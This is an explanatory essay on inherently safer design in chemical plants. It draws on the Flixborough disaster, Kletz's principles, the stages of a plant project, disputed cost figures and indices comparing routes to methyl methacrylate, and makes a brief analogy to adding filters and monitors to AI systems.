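# The timing and slow adoption of inherently safer design, in chemical plants and in AI

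## What inherently safer design is, and the stages of building a chemical plant

Inherently safer design is an approach to engineering that removes or reduces hazards instead of adding equipment and procedures to control them. For example, finding a way to make a product without a toxic gas makes a plant inherently safer, while fitting gas detectors also makes it safer but leaves the gas in place. The idea took its present form in Britain in the 1970s, after an explosion at a chemical works near Flixborough in Lincolnshire.

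The Flixborough works made caprolactam, the raw material for nylon 6. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June 1974 a temporary pipe broke, a cloud of cyclohexane vapour spread and ignited, and the explosion killed 28 workers and injured 36. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, from which nobody escaped. The official Court of Inquiry counted 1,821 damaged houses in the area and thought there would have been far more casualties on a working day (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975).

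Cyclohexane is a liquid much like petrol. At Flixborough it flowed through a chain of six reactors, where air turned some of it into the intermediates for caprolactam at 155°C and about nine times atmospheric pressure. At atmospheric pressure it boils at about 81°C, so only the pressure in the reactors kept it liquid, and any leak would turn at once to vapour and spray. The reaction was slow, and the operators kept the conversion low because pushing it further would have made unwanted by-products. The fluid leaving the reactors was therefore still 94% cyclohexane, which distillation columns separated and returned to the start. For every tonne that reacted, nearly 16 tonnes were recycled. According to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, 40 to 60 tonnes escaped, and the cloud ignited 25 to 35 seconds later.

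Two months earlier the managers had found a crack about six feet long in one of the reactors. They took that reactor out and joined its neighbours with a bypass made from a bent length of 20-inch pipe. Nobody calculated whether the pipe and the flexible joints at its ends would bear the load, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The Court blamed this modification for destroying the integrity of "a well designed and constructed plant". Some investigators thought that a smaller fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe had made the bypass fail, and the British safety regulator, HSE, still allows for this possibility in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*.

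Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, concluded that, whatever broke the pipe, there was too much hot cyclohexane behind it. In 1977 he gave a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry titled "What you don't have, can't leak", and published it the next year. He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable and toxic materials, whether less hazardous ones would do, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. Dennis Hendershot, who worked for 35 years at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, quotes the published text in AIChE (2012), a primer for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Kletz wrote that designers had given no conscious thought to the quantity of material and had "accepted whatever inventory was called for by the design". He wanted designers to make a low quantity one of their aims. He did not want to ban plants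 with large quantities, which he thought good design and operation could keep under control.

Engineers already understood that quantities, materials and operating conditions mattered, as The Chemical Engineer's profile *Trevor Kletz* points out, but they had no concept that connected them. The Court had come close to one when it suggested that in many cases money spent on making the original plant safer might bring a better return than elaborate systems to deal with its inadequacies. It did not develop the idea, because the minister had asked for causes and immediate lessons.

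### Four principles

Engineers now usually sort the ways to remove or shrink a hazard under four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. (Kletz's own names for the first three were intensification, substitution and attenuation.)

Minimising means holding less of the dangerous material. In *Inherently Safer Design*, Hendershot (2004) describes a European company that used phosgene, a very toxic gas, and stored many tons of it between the process that made it and the process that used it. The company developed a continuous process that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it directly to the process that uses it. A plant's inventory, the quantity of hazardous material it holds at one time, need not depend much on its output. Kletz points out in *Inherently Safer Plants* that, in theory, 20,000 tonnes a year will pass through a pipe 5 cm across.

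Substituting means using a less dangerous material or reaction. A public swimming pool that disinfects its water with a solid chlorinating agent has no cylinders of chlorine gas to leak. Moderating means keeping the material but handling it in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. A factory that moulds plastic from pellets instead of fine powder avoids the dust clouds that can explode. Simplifying means leaving out needless complication, which removes some chances for error and breakage. Kletz's example is a tank with translucent plastic walls for a non-flammable liquid. The operator can see the level, so the tank may not need a gauge that could fail.

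A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard can make another worse. Carbon dioxide under high pressure can replace a flammable, toxic solvent in some extraction processes, but the high-pressure equipment is itself a hazard. A change can also move a risk elsewhere. The US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes a plant that shrinks its storage tank and then has to take deliveries by road instead of rail. A rail car holds roughly ten times as much as a truck, so the plant needs more shipments, and they travel on public roads.

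### Inherent, passive, active and procedural safety

Removing a hazard is one of four kinds of safety measure, and Kletz explained the differences with fire. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive because it protects the vessel by being there, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. The inherently safer solution, where there is one, is to remove the hazard by using a non-flammable material. Procedural measures depend on people following rules, as when a company trains an operator to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor if the temperature passes 75°C.

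Add-on protection controls a hazard without removing it. It includes alarms, relief valves, sprays, procedures and interlocks (devices that shut equipment down automatically). Flixborough had a good deal of it. Safety valves would open if the pressure in the reactors reached 11 kg/cm², against a normal 8.8, and analysers would cut off the air and flood the system with nitrogen if they detected too much oxygen. The designers had guarded against particular failures, but not the one that happened. The Court found that the bypass gave way at a pressure too low to open the safety valves.

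The National Research Council notes that any of the four kinds can make the worst accident less likely. Reducing the hazard itself also limits how bad that accident can be, because a plant cannot release more than it holds.

The kinds are not always easy to tell apart. If a reactor's walls are strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, some engineers would call it inherently safer, while others would call it passive because the pressure still builds up inside. Hendershot thinks the label doesn't matter as long as the design is sound. That is sensible advice for a designer, but ignoring the label makes it harder to count how often companies have adopted inherently safer designs. He also holds that the usual order of reliability (inherent, then passive, active and procedural) has exceptions, and that nearly every plant needs some of each.

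### The stages of a plant project

A company designs a chemical plant in stages. Firms divide these stages slightly differently, but they make the decisions in much the same order.

During research and development, chemists settle the route, which is the sequence of reactions and raw materials used to make the product. They also choose solvents and catalysts and find the temperatures and pressures at which the reactions run. A small choice at this stage can permanently remove a hazard. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd describe a common reaction whose usual catalyst, dimethylformamide, also produced a potent carcinogen. Chemists replaced it with triethylamine, and the carcinogen no longer formed. Murphy and Ackroyd warn that solvents and raw materials are often difficult to change later in a project.

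The Flixborough accident depended on a choice of route. The original plant, which started up in 1967, made its main intermediate from phenol. Almost at once the company began designing an extension to raise capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year, and for it chose to oxidise cyclohexane instead. The Court said the change "introduced a new dimension" to safety, because the works now had to store cyclohexane and circulate large quantities of it hot and under pressure. The phenol route may not have been safer overall, since phenol is toxic and the old process needed hydrogen. The Court did not compare the two routes.

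During preliminary engineering, engineers turn the route into a flowsheet, a diagram of the main process steps and the flows between them. They decide what kind of reactor to use, how to separate the products, how much to recycle and whether to store intermediates, and the company chooses a site. Research and development and preliminary engineering together form the concept stage. In guidance that Murphy and Ackroyd quote, British regulators say that conceptual design sets the "fundamental level of inherent safety" of an installation.

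In basic engineering, engineers develop the flowsheet into piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument, and draw a plot plan of where everything will stand. With these drawings a company can carry out a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study. A team goes through the diagrams one line at a time and applies guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to the flow, pressure and temperature in each. For "no flow" in a cooling line, for instance, the team asks what could stop the water, what would happen then, and what protection the plant has. Because a HAZOP needs such detailed drawings, it normally comes at the end of basic engineering or early in detailed engineering, when the route and the flowsheet are already fixed. According to Kletz, the usual procedure was to find the hazards in this way and then add protective equipment.

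Quantitative risk assessment normally takes place at about the same point, though an analyst can make a rough version earlier. It estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. The analyst lists the ways material could escape, estimates how often each would happen, usually from records of past equipment failures, and calculates how far the fire, blast or gas would reach and how many people it would harm. If a pipe is likely to break once in 100,000 years and the break would kill ten people, the pipe contributes an average of one death per 10,000 years. The total for the plant is the sum of these contributions. The calculation has to wait for the drawings because it needs the sizes of pipes and vessels and their distances from people.

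An estimate of risk does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. The Court at Flixborough accepted that no plant can be absolutely safe and that what counts as tolerable depends on the society and the time. British practice uses a test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The word "grossly" favours safety, because the company must still take a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit.

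During detailed engineering, engineers specify each piece of equipment, the exact runs of pipe, and the number and size of parallel units. They can still reduce hazards at this stage by choosing a heat exchanger that holds less liquid or by shortening a pipe, and small differences in dimensions can matter. Kletz mentions a new plant that copied an old one except that its floors were 10 feet apart instead of 8, and the difference was just enough to stop liquid from circulating by natural convection. During construction, contractors build the plant from the drawings, and changing the design means tearing something out.

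The operating stage lasts longest, and companies can still make a plant inherently safer during it. After the toxic gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, many companies drastically cut their stocks of hazardous intermediates. Hendershot describes a plant that had run for more than 20 years when a pipe burst in an empty building one weekend. Laboratory work traced the burst to a previously unknown decomposition reaction promoted by water, and the company then eliminated sources of water from its vessels wherever it could. People also modify plants in a hurry during this stage, as they did at Flixborough.

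### Two claims about timing and adoption

Much of the literature on inherently safer design rests on the claim that the chances to remove a hazard are largest at the concept stage and shrink afterwards. The National Research Council calls this clear, because early on nobody has chosen the technology or built anything, and customers have not yet tested samples or committed themselves to a product with particular properties. Hendershot agrees that the best opportunities come early but insists that it is "never too late". The two positions are compatible, but they leave open how much a company loses by waiting, and whether it loses the option altogether or only has to pay more for it.

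Around 1991, Kletz wrote that the chemical industry as a whole had been slow to adopt inherently safer designs, though *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, reports that ICI made inherently safer design a procedure for every project in the 1970s. When Kletz looked for examples, a computer search for "inherently safer design" found few papers, mainly his own, and he suspected that indexers tend to miss abstract concepts. The lack of papers is also weak evidence of slow adoption because some companies may have reduced a chemical inventory to save money and never described it as a safety measure.

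According to Hendershot, the strategies are not specific to any industry. The question of timing also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers first choose a model's architecture and training data and can then add filters and monitors to the finished system.

All the evidence on the two claims has weaknesses. Engineers' arguments about project stages rest more on experience and logic than on measurement. Comparisons of routes depend on scores, and the National Research Council found no consensus on how to measure inherent safety. Accident records leave out plants that never had the hazard, and they reflect what investigators looked for. At Flixborough, for example, the Court concentrated on the pipe and Kletz on the inventory. Surveys include only the opinions of people who reply, and case reports are skewed toward projects that somebody wanted to publish. Where the law requires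 a review of safer alternatives, much of the record comes from the companies under review.

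## The argument that safety options shrink as design decisions are made

Engineers derive the claim that a hazard is easiest to remove early from the order in which a company makes its decisions.

David Edwards (2004), in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?*, argues that a company can avoid a major hazard only by fundamentally changing the product, the raw materials, the chemistry or the production process.

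In the early 1990s HSE funded a study of how firms design plants. Mansfield and Cassidy describe it in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design* and conclude that a company has made most of the decisions that affect a plant's inherent safety by the end of conceptual design. The earliest decision is what to sell, which the company makes before it chooses the chemical route and the flowsheet. For example, an insect repellent can meet much the same need as an insecticide, and a water-based paint can replace a solvent-based one.

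Each design choice becomes the starting point for the next. *Inherent safety in process plant design* (Heikkilä, 1999), a Finnish doctoral thesis, lists the information each stage produces. Chemists supply the reactions and the properties of the materials. Engineers use these to calculate how much material and energy will flow through the plant and at what temperatures and pressures. They then use those figures to size each vessel and pipe, and write the specifications for suppliers based on the sizes.

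Changing an early choice means redoing the work that depends on it. Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* gives the example of a chlorinated organic chemical. Chemists may be able to make it with chlorine gas, with a different chlorinating agent, or from a compound that already contains chlorine and needs no chlorination step. If they choose the gas, engineers will design a chlorine supply, corrosion-resistant pipes, gas detectors and an emergency plan for the neighbours. Switching to the chlorine-containing compound a year later would make much of that design useless, and the new reaction would need its own experiments and equipment.

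Edwards reprints a letter from Stanley Grossel, a process designer who had worked in the industry since 1950. Grossel wrote that his managers often handed him a finished process and told him to design a plant for it. When he said that the process was hazardous and should be changed, they answered that it was too late, the company had already spent too much time and money, and he should add as much safety equipment as he needed. Their answer was partly sound, since a change would have meant more work and delay, but the money already spent was a poor reason because the company could not get it back whichever process it chose.

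Kletz drew the argument as a curve, which Heikkilä reproduces. In it, opportunities for inherently safer features fall steadily through seven stages, from concept to operation. The vertical axis has no scale and the line isn't based on data, so the curve illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it.

The argument is mainly about how much depends on a choice, and only indirectly about when the choice is made. Edwards says that the fundamental decisions cannot be altered later, but he also describes distillation towers, where designers often specify trays although packing (a filling of small pieces or structured sheets) holds less liquid and usually makes the tower smaller and cheaper. Companies often replace the trays with packing years later to raise output, which they can do because most of the plant around the tower stays as it was. Similarly, stocks of intermediates gave operators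 some flexibility, but little else depended on them, which helps explain why companies could cut them so quickly after Bhopal. The argument is strongest for the choice of route, because far more depends on it.

### The 80% figure

Writers often support the argument with a percentage. According to Mansfield and Cassidy, up to 80% of the cost of a process plant can be committed by the time engineers have drawn the conceptual flowsheet. They cite notes from a one-day symposium that their own project held at Bootle in 1992. They give no data or method, so readers can't tell which plants the figure covers or whether anyone measured it.

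Even if the 80% figure is right, it estimates only how much money depends on early design choices. It does not show how hard those choices are to undo or what share of the hazards they fix. A company commits a cost when it makes a decision that will require it to pay later if it keeps to the design. When the flowsheet is ready, the company has spent little beyond the wages of some chemists and engineers, though the flowsheet may call for a high-pressure reactor and a refrigeration unit that will make up much of the final bill. The next day, the company can still discard the flowsheet and lose only the work that went into it. Reversal becomes expensive later, as engineers build on the flowsheet and the company signs contracts.

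Other fields use similar percentages for different kinds of cost. Cluett, in *Life cycle costing-design to cost concepts*, writes that a company decides about 70% of the total cost of owning an asset at the concept stage and a further 20% during engineering and construction, and can influence only 10% afterwards. That total includes decades of running costs, whereas Mansfield and Cassidy were writing about the cost of the plant. Product designers usually claim that design determines 70% to 90% of a product's manufacturing cost.

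Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, tried to find out where the product designers' figure came from. A well-known textbook had taken a figure of 70% from a magazine article, which had taken it from an internal study at Ford. When they tracked the study down, a Ford employee told them "that was just an informal survey, I wouldn't base too much on it". Another reference led to Rolls-Royce, where engineers had reviewed 2,000 drawings of parts and found that 80% of the opportunities to cut costs required a change to the part's design. That 80% is a share of the possible savings, so it does not show that design determines 80% of the cost.

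Ulrich and Pearson also doubted that the claim had a clear meaning. One common reading, that the lowest possible manufacturing cost is 80% of the highest once the design is fixed, fails because a factory can always be run worse, so there is no highest cost. They add that design can determine a cost that designers can't control. If an electrical component must contain a certain amount of gold for physical reasons, the price of gold may determine most of its cost, so the firm might do better to hire a good gold trader.

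To test the claim, the researchers took apart 18 drip coffee makers that made equally good coffee. They recorded the parts, materials and assembly work in each, then estimated what each would cost to make in six hypothetical factories, one well run and one badly run at each of three levels of local costs. Differences between designs changed the cost slightly less than differences between factories did, but this result depended heavily on which factories were included. For a firm with a narrower choice of plants, design accounted for a range of 48% of the average cost and manufacturing for 31%. Coffee makers are also very different from chemical plants, where the chemical route dictates much of the equipment. The study undermines the idea of a universal percentage, but it does not show that early choices matter little in chemical engineering.

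Barton, Love and Taylor (2001) dispute the figure on different grounds in *Design determines 70% of cost*. They argue that a design decision is one in a series, and that its cost depends on later decisions and on the state of the business that carries it out. In experiments on a simulated company, they found a benefit from evaluating designs against the actual state of the business.

The safety argument depends on how much it costs to change a decision, and *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017) came closer to measuring that. It studied two programmes in which an aerospace company developed unmanned aircraft, over seven years and with 275 person-years of work. The researchers identified 58 design defects that made an aircraft miss a requirement, traced each one to the task where it began, and counted the tasks that engineers had to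 repeat. Defects that began before the concept freeze, the review at which the company fixes the concept, caused much more rework than later ones. The exact ratio is unclear because the abstract gives a factor of five and the conclusion a factor of 13. The company left nine defects in place because correcting them would have cost too much.

Tan and colleagues also report that early decisions accounted for 86% of the cost, which they see as support for the 80% rule. But their "early" extends to the design freeze, well after the concept freeze. The concept stage alone accounted for 33.5%, which is still a lot for only 17 of the 135 activities they counted. These costs came from missed requirements at a single aerospace firm, so the numbers may not carry over to hazards in chemical plants. The early errors were so expensive mainly because nobody could detect them until the aircraft reached testing,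 and that explanation probably does carry over.

### Freedom comes before knowledge

The main objection to the argument for acting early is that a company has the most freedom to remove a hazard when it knows the least about it. David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People cannot easily predict the effects of a technology until it is developed and widely used, and by then so much depends on it that it is hard to change. Hurme and Rahman, writing about chemical processes in 2005, called the same difficulty the "design paradox".

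During the preliminary design of a chemical plant, according to Heikkilä, engineers know only the raw materials, products and by-products, the rough capacity, the main steps, and an approximate range of temperatures and pressures, which is too little for a full HAZOP. Mansfield, Turney and colleagues (1995) reviewed accident investigations in *How to Integrate Inherent SHE in Process Development and Plant Design* and found that in major disasters the designers had often not appreciated the hazards. They wrote that inherent safety cannot help in such cases because "you need to know the hazards first".

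Some hazards are much easier to know about than others. Designers can learn that cyclohexane burns or that chlorine is toxic without a HAZOP, and anyone planning the Flixborough extension could have found the boiling point of cyclohexane in a handbook. With hazards like these, the problem is more that designers have no reason to ask than that they can't find the answer. By contrast, the decomposition that burst a pipe in Hendershot's example had gone unnoticed through more than 20 years of operation. Collingridge's dilemma is a serious obstacle for hazards of that kind but a much weaker one for flammability, toxicity and large inventories.

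The usual reply to the objection is that a company can get the knowledge earlier. Chemists can test materials for toxicity and instability, and reactions for explosive behaviour, while still working in the laboratory. Engineers can use the few facts available at that stage to calculate a safety index, a score that ranks designs by hazard. One early index needs only estimates of inventory, flammability, explosiveness, toxicity, temperature, pressure and yield.

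Design teams can even adapt HAZOP to look for alternatives. Heikkilä reports Kletz's distinction between the ordinary study, in which a team tries to prevent every deviation, and a study of the flowsheet, in which the team looks for deviations that may suggest a better process. If the guide word is "less" and the subject is temperature, an ordinary team asks what would go wrong if the reactor cooled, while a team studying the flowsheet can ask whether the reaction might run cooler all the time. Mansfield and Cassidy proposed a similar exercise in which chemists and engineers together mark each alternative with a plus, a zero or a minus, according to how its safety compares with the original's. Teams have another opportunity during front-end engineering, the work before detailed design. *Integrate Health, Safety, and Environment into Engineering Projects* (Edwards, Ray and colleagues, 2013)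 includes an inherently safer process review among the hazard analyses to do then.

Mansfield and colleagues interviewed more than 20 companies across Europe in the 1990s and found that few formally involved a safety specialist while developing a process. About a third had brought one in by the design stage. For many, the first structured safety review was the HAZOP of the detailed design, when it was too late to change much. David Edwards offers a financial reason for this delay. Companies examine many product ideas but build plants for only a few, so they spend little on each idea at the start and leave most safety work until a project has proved technically and economically feasible.

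### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that removing a hazard is worth 20 to a company, in any unit of money. As the project advances, removal gets more expensive, but someone is also more likely to have recognised the hazard. The expected gain at each stage is the chance that someone has recognised it, multiplied by the difference between the value of removal and its cost.

| Stage | Cost of removal | Chance that someone has recognised the hazard | Expected gain |
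|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × (20 − 1) = 3.8 |
| Basic engineering | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 × (20 − 5) = 9 |
| Construction | 50 | 0.9 | 0, since the company would not pay 50 to gain 20 |

The expected gain is highest at basic engineering, even though removing the hazard then costs five times as much as at the concept stage. Suppose the company spends 3 on early laboratory tests and a flowsheet review, which raise the chance of recognising the hazard at the concept stage from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected gain at the concept stage becomes 0.7 × 19 − 3 = 10.3, which is now the highest.

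In the table, the company chooses one stage in advance, but in practice it can act whenever someone notices the hazard. Without the early study it would then gain 9.8, made up of 3.8 from the concept stage and 0.4 × 15 = 6 from hazards noticed during basic engineering. With the study it gains at least 10.3, and somewhat more if engineers later catch part of what the study missed. The study is still worth doing, but its advantage is smaller than in the first comparison.

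David Edwards's point about abandoned projects matters more. If the company builds only one in four of the plants it studies, it spends 12 on early studies for every plant it builds, and the expected gain drops from 10.3 to 1.3. Waiting would then be better, unless an equally effective study cost less than about 0.9 per candidate plant. A sensible company might therefore run a quick, cheap screen on every idea and keep the expensive tests for the ones that pass. Edwards complains that many published tools are too complicated for the short time and small budgets available at the start, when the example suggests simplicity is most valuable.

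The value of 20 is the hardest number to obtain in practice. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center (2002), a research centre at Texas A&M University, lists measuring the degree of inherent safety as the first challenge in comparing designs. The cut-off at 20 is also too simple for Britain, where the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test would keep some later and costlier changes under consideration.

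### Openings in plants that already exist

Several engineers worry that the argument for early action gives the owners of existing plants an excuse not to act. Santo, Rose and colleagues (2023) say in *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* that people often think inherently safer design suits only new plants, which can make it hard to persuade managers to hold a review. They accept that the design phase offers more opportunities to apply it.

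The two sides disagree partly because they have different changes in mind. In his 2012 primer for CEP, the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Hendershot separates the basic process from the components that make up the plant. He points out that nobody can make petrol without a flammability hazard, but a refinery can still hold less of it and use safer equipment. In *Consider Inherent Safety at Your Plant*, he also calls eliminating a hazard first-order inherent safety and making the safeguards more robust second-order. Most existing plants still have opportunities for second-order changes. These are worth making, but Kletz was asking for first-order changes when he asked whether a plant needed the material at all. Counting both kinds together would make late action look more effective than it is.

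New options can also appear over time. Hendershot notes that an alternative that was not feasible when a company built its plant may have become so since. Mansfield and Cassidy suggest that a project team should appoint someone to think about the "plant after next", so that ideas that come too late for one design are ready for another. A company that builds similar plants repeatedly can avoid part of Collingridge's dilemma this way, because its experience of operating one plant is available early in the design of the next, though this does little for the people who live beside the first plant.

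Some owners have changed running plants because a regulator made them review the alternatives, and others can choose a convenient time. Victor Edwards, an engineer at Aker Solutions, and his co-author Chosnek acknowledge in *Making Existing Process Plants Inherently Safer* that changing an existing plant is often much more difficult and costly than changing a new design, partly because the plant loses production during the work. They add that a review can frequently find improvements that fit into scheduled maintenance. The plant is idle then anyway, so an owner who has done the review in time pays for equipment and labour but loses little or no extra production.

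## Comparisons of alternative routes to the same chemical

If the choice of route determines most of a plant's hazards, some routes to the same product should be much more dangerous than others. In 1993 David Edwards and Duncan Lawrence, of Loughborough University in England, tried to measure the difference with a safety index, which they applied to six ways of making methyl methacrylate, the raw material for acrylic glass. Lawrence's *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes* (1996) gives the scores and costs, along with other engineers' opinions of them.

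### How the index works

Engineers already had indices for fire and explosion hazards, notably those of Dow and ICI's Mond division, but these require vessel sizes or a plant layout. Edwards and Lawrence wanted an index that chemists could use while still choosing a route, so they listed 19 properties that might matter and kept seven.

Three of the seven describe the conditions of a reaction. A temperature between 10 and 30°C scores 0, and the score rises by about a point for every 100°C, to a maximum of 10. Pressure scores from 1 to 10, with extra points for extreme pressures. Yield, the share of the raw material that becomes the wanted product, scores 0 if it is complete and 10 if it is below 10%, because a poor yield means more material in the plant.

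The other four describe each chemical. Inventory is the number of tonnes in the reactor. Lawrence usually had to estimate it by assuming material stays there for an hour. Toxicity depends on the concentration that workers may safely breathe, flammability on how easily the vapour catches fire, and explosiveness on how wide a range of mixtures with air will explode.

For each reaction, the analyst adds up the four scores of each chemical, keeps only the highest total, and adds the three scores for the conditions. The route's score is the sum over all its reactions, and a higher score means a more hazardous route. For example, one route begins by making hydrogen cyanide from methane, ammonia and oxygen at 1,200°C. The conditions score 10 for temperature, 1 for pressure and 4 for a yield of 64%. Hydrogen cyanide scores 1 for inventory and 4 each for toxicity, flammability and explosiveness, so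 the reaction scores 28.

The two researchers set the weights themselves. They shortened several scales from the older indices. For instance, the Mond scale for quantity ran to 1,000 and its scale for pressure reached 150 at 8,000 psi, and both became scales of 10. Lawrence explains that at this stage nobody knew whether some properties should count for more than others. Values on the boundary between two bands can also be scored inconsistently. The exposure limit for hydrogen cyanide, 10 parts per million, is on the boundary between two toxicity bands, and he gives it 3 points in a worked example and 4 in his results.

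### Six routes to methyl methacrylate

The usual route to methyl methacrylate went through acetone cyanohydrin, took six reactions, and used hydrogen cyanide and sulphuric acid. The other routes started from ethylene (in two versions), propylene, isobutylene or tertiary butyl alcohol. Lawrence took the costs from a consultancy's report on plants in Western Europe in 1988, each making 50,000 tonnes a year. Some costs came from operating plants and others from design studies. The cash cost covers running the plant, and the last column adds a 20% return on the money invested.

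| Route | Reactions | Index score | Cash cost (German marks per tonne) | Cost with 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 47 | 927 | 1,640 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 49 | 1,078 | 1,753 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 3 | 52 | 1,074 | 1,525 |
| Propylene | 4 | 67 | 1,026 | 1,765 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 4 | 79 | 1,332 | 2,038 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 103 | 1,433 | 2,412 |

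The worst route scored more than twice as high as the best, a gap far too large to come from rounding at the edges of scoring bands. This does not mean the worst route is twice as dangerous, because the points have no unit. The two-point difference between the tertiary butyl alcohol and isobutylene routes means little because the processes are nearly the same.

Kletz had claimed that inherently safer plants are also cheaper. In these six cases, the index score accounted for 90% of the variation in cost including a return on investment, 82% of the variation in cash cost, and only 52% of the variation in the cost of the main equipment. Lawrence warned against concluding from six routes that safer plants are cheaper. The number of reactions probably affects both the score and the costs, because each extra reaction adds points to the score and requires more equipment.

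The figures also show how building a plant can lock a company in to the worse route. A company with no plant would avoid acetone cyanohydrin, which costs 2,412 marks a tonne including a return on the investment. A company that has already paid for an acetone cyanohydrin plant needs only 1,433 marks a tonne to keep it running, compared with the 1,640 it would need from a new tertiary butyl alcohol plant. On these estimates, switching to tertiary butyl alcohol would pay only if the company accepted a return below about 14%.

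### Checking the scores against experts

Lawrence asked eight engineers, including Kletz, to rank the six routes. In the first round they had at most two hours and relied on "gut feeling". In the second they scored each reaction from 1 to 5, with the reactions in random order, and Lawrence added up the scores for each route. Both times the panel as a whole agreed with the index on the three safest routes and their order. The overall rank correlation with the index, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.83 in the first round and 0.94 in the second.

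Much of this agreement came from the number of reactions in each route. When Lawrence compared scores for single reactions, the experts' scores correlated poorly with the index, at between 0.17 and 0.57 for the danger of a major accident. When he divided each route's index score by its number of reactions, the averages all fell between about 16 and 20, and the acetone cyanohydrin route moved from most hazardous to third.

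The panel disagreed about whether the points should simply be added up. One member argued that more reactions mean more pipework and so more places for leaks, while others doubted that two reactions are exactly twice as bad as one. They also objected to adding points for temperature to points for pressure, which Lawrence later called the "apples and pears" problem.

The experts were not a fully independent check either, since five of the eight had a connection with Loughborough. The panel also said that its members had no practice in judging routes this way. Two had lowered their estimate of the danger of acetone cyanohydrin because they had worked at plants that made it. They may have known something that the index left out, or they may have got used to the hazard.

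Lawrence tested the index against opinions, not accidents. He recommended a statistical study of where incidents start, so that later versions could account for how likely each part of a plant is to leak. Without such evidence, a low score shows that a route has fewer of the features engineers consider dangerous, but not that plants using it have fewer accidents.

### How much the choice of method changes the ranking

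The largest flaw in the first index was its treatment of inventory. All seven experts who rated the importance of the properties gave inventory the top mark, but every reactor in the comparison fell into the lowest band, 0.1 to 250 tonnes, so inventory had no effect on the ranking. The 40 to 60 tonnes that escaped at Flixborough would have scored 1, the same as 100 kilograms. The explosiveness scale was also flawed. It scored ammonia worse than pentane because ammonia explodes over a wider range of concentrations in air, although pentane ignites at a much lower concentration.

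Changing the weights has little effect on the ranking. If the chemical scores count double, the order of the six routes stays the same. If the scores for reaction conditions count double, methyl propionate ties with tertiary butyl alcohol, but only because Lawrence had no temperature, pressure or yield for one of the reactions in the methyl propionate route, and the missing values counted as zero.

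Changing what the index covers has a much larger effect. Lawrence built a second index that included the equipment for separating products and the storage of raw materials. He estimated how many people a release of each chemical could kill, then added up the possible deaths for each route.

| Route | Possible deaths, reactors and separation | Possible deaths, storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 11 | 51 | 62 |
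| Propylene | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| Isobutylene | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 15 | 104 | 121 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 15 | 128 | 143 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 27 | 153 | 180 |

Tertiary butyl alcohol remained the safest route and acetone cyanohydrin the most hazardous, but methyl propionate fell from third safest to fifth and propylene rose from fourth to second. Propylene's rise is suspicious because its first reaction uses hydrogen fluoride and carbon monoxide, both highly toxic, and Lawrence had no data to calculate deaths from a toxic release at that step. The experts, who did take the hydrogen fluoride into account, had ranked propylene last in their first round.

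Between 82% and 90% of the possible deaths came from storage. This complicates the claim about timing, because owners can reduce their stocks later, as many did after Bhopal. An acetone cyanohydrin plant that stored nothing would have a total of 27, less than half that of a tertiary butyl alcohol plant with ordinary stocks. But few plants can operate without storage, and the route still determines which chemicals they need to store. The totals also leave out how likely accidents are. Lawrence thought trouble was more likely in the reactors and separation equipment, which run at high temperatures and pressures, than in storage.

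Researchers have since applied many other indices to the same six routes and compared the results with the older scores. Agreement between two indices shows that they make similar assumptions, which is weaker evidence than agreement with what happens in real plants.

### Trade-offs that a single score hides

*Challenges in Implementing Inherent Safety Principles in New and Existing Chemical Processes* (Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center, 2002) gives the example of two solvents, one toxic but not flammable and the other flammable but not toxic, and suggests that there may be no right answer to which is inherently safer. An index will always produce an answer, but that answer depends on how its makers weighted toxicity against flammability.

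Which option is safer can also depend on who is at risk. A plant can receive its chlorine in one-ton cylinders or in a 90-ton rail car. The rail car is safer for the workers who would otherwise connect and disconnect cylinders several times a day. The cylinders are safer for people who live a few miles away, because a single cylinder does not hold enough gas to reach them. A single score has to favour one group or average the two, and it may not be obvious which its makers chose.

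Refrigerants are a harder case because the hazard was unknown when companies chose between them. Companies adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as inherently safer replacements for refrigerants such as ammonia, since CFCs were neither flammable nor acutely toxic. Scientists later found that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Heikkilä repeats Hendershot's observation that CFC replacements are often more flammable or more toxic. Edwards and Lawrence's seven properties do not include ozone damage and would have favoured CFCs. Adding a score for environmental harm would not have helped when companies first chose CFCs, because nobody then suspected the effect.

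The Center concluded that, without an agreed measure, the law could at most require companies to evaluate inherently safer options.

### Tools for the concept stage

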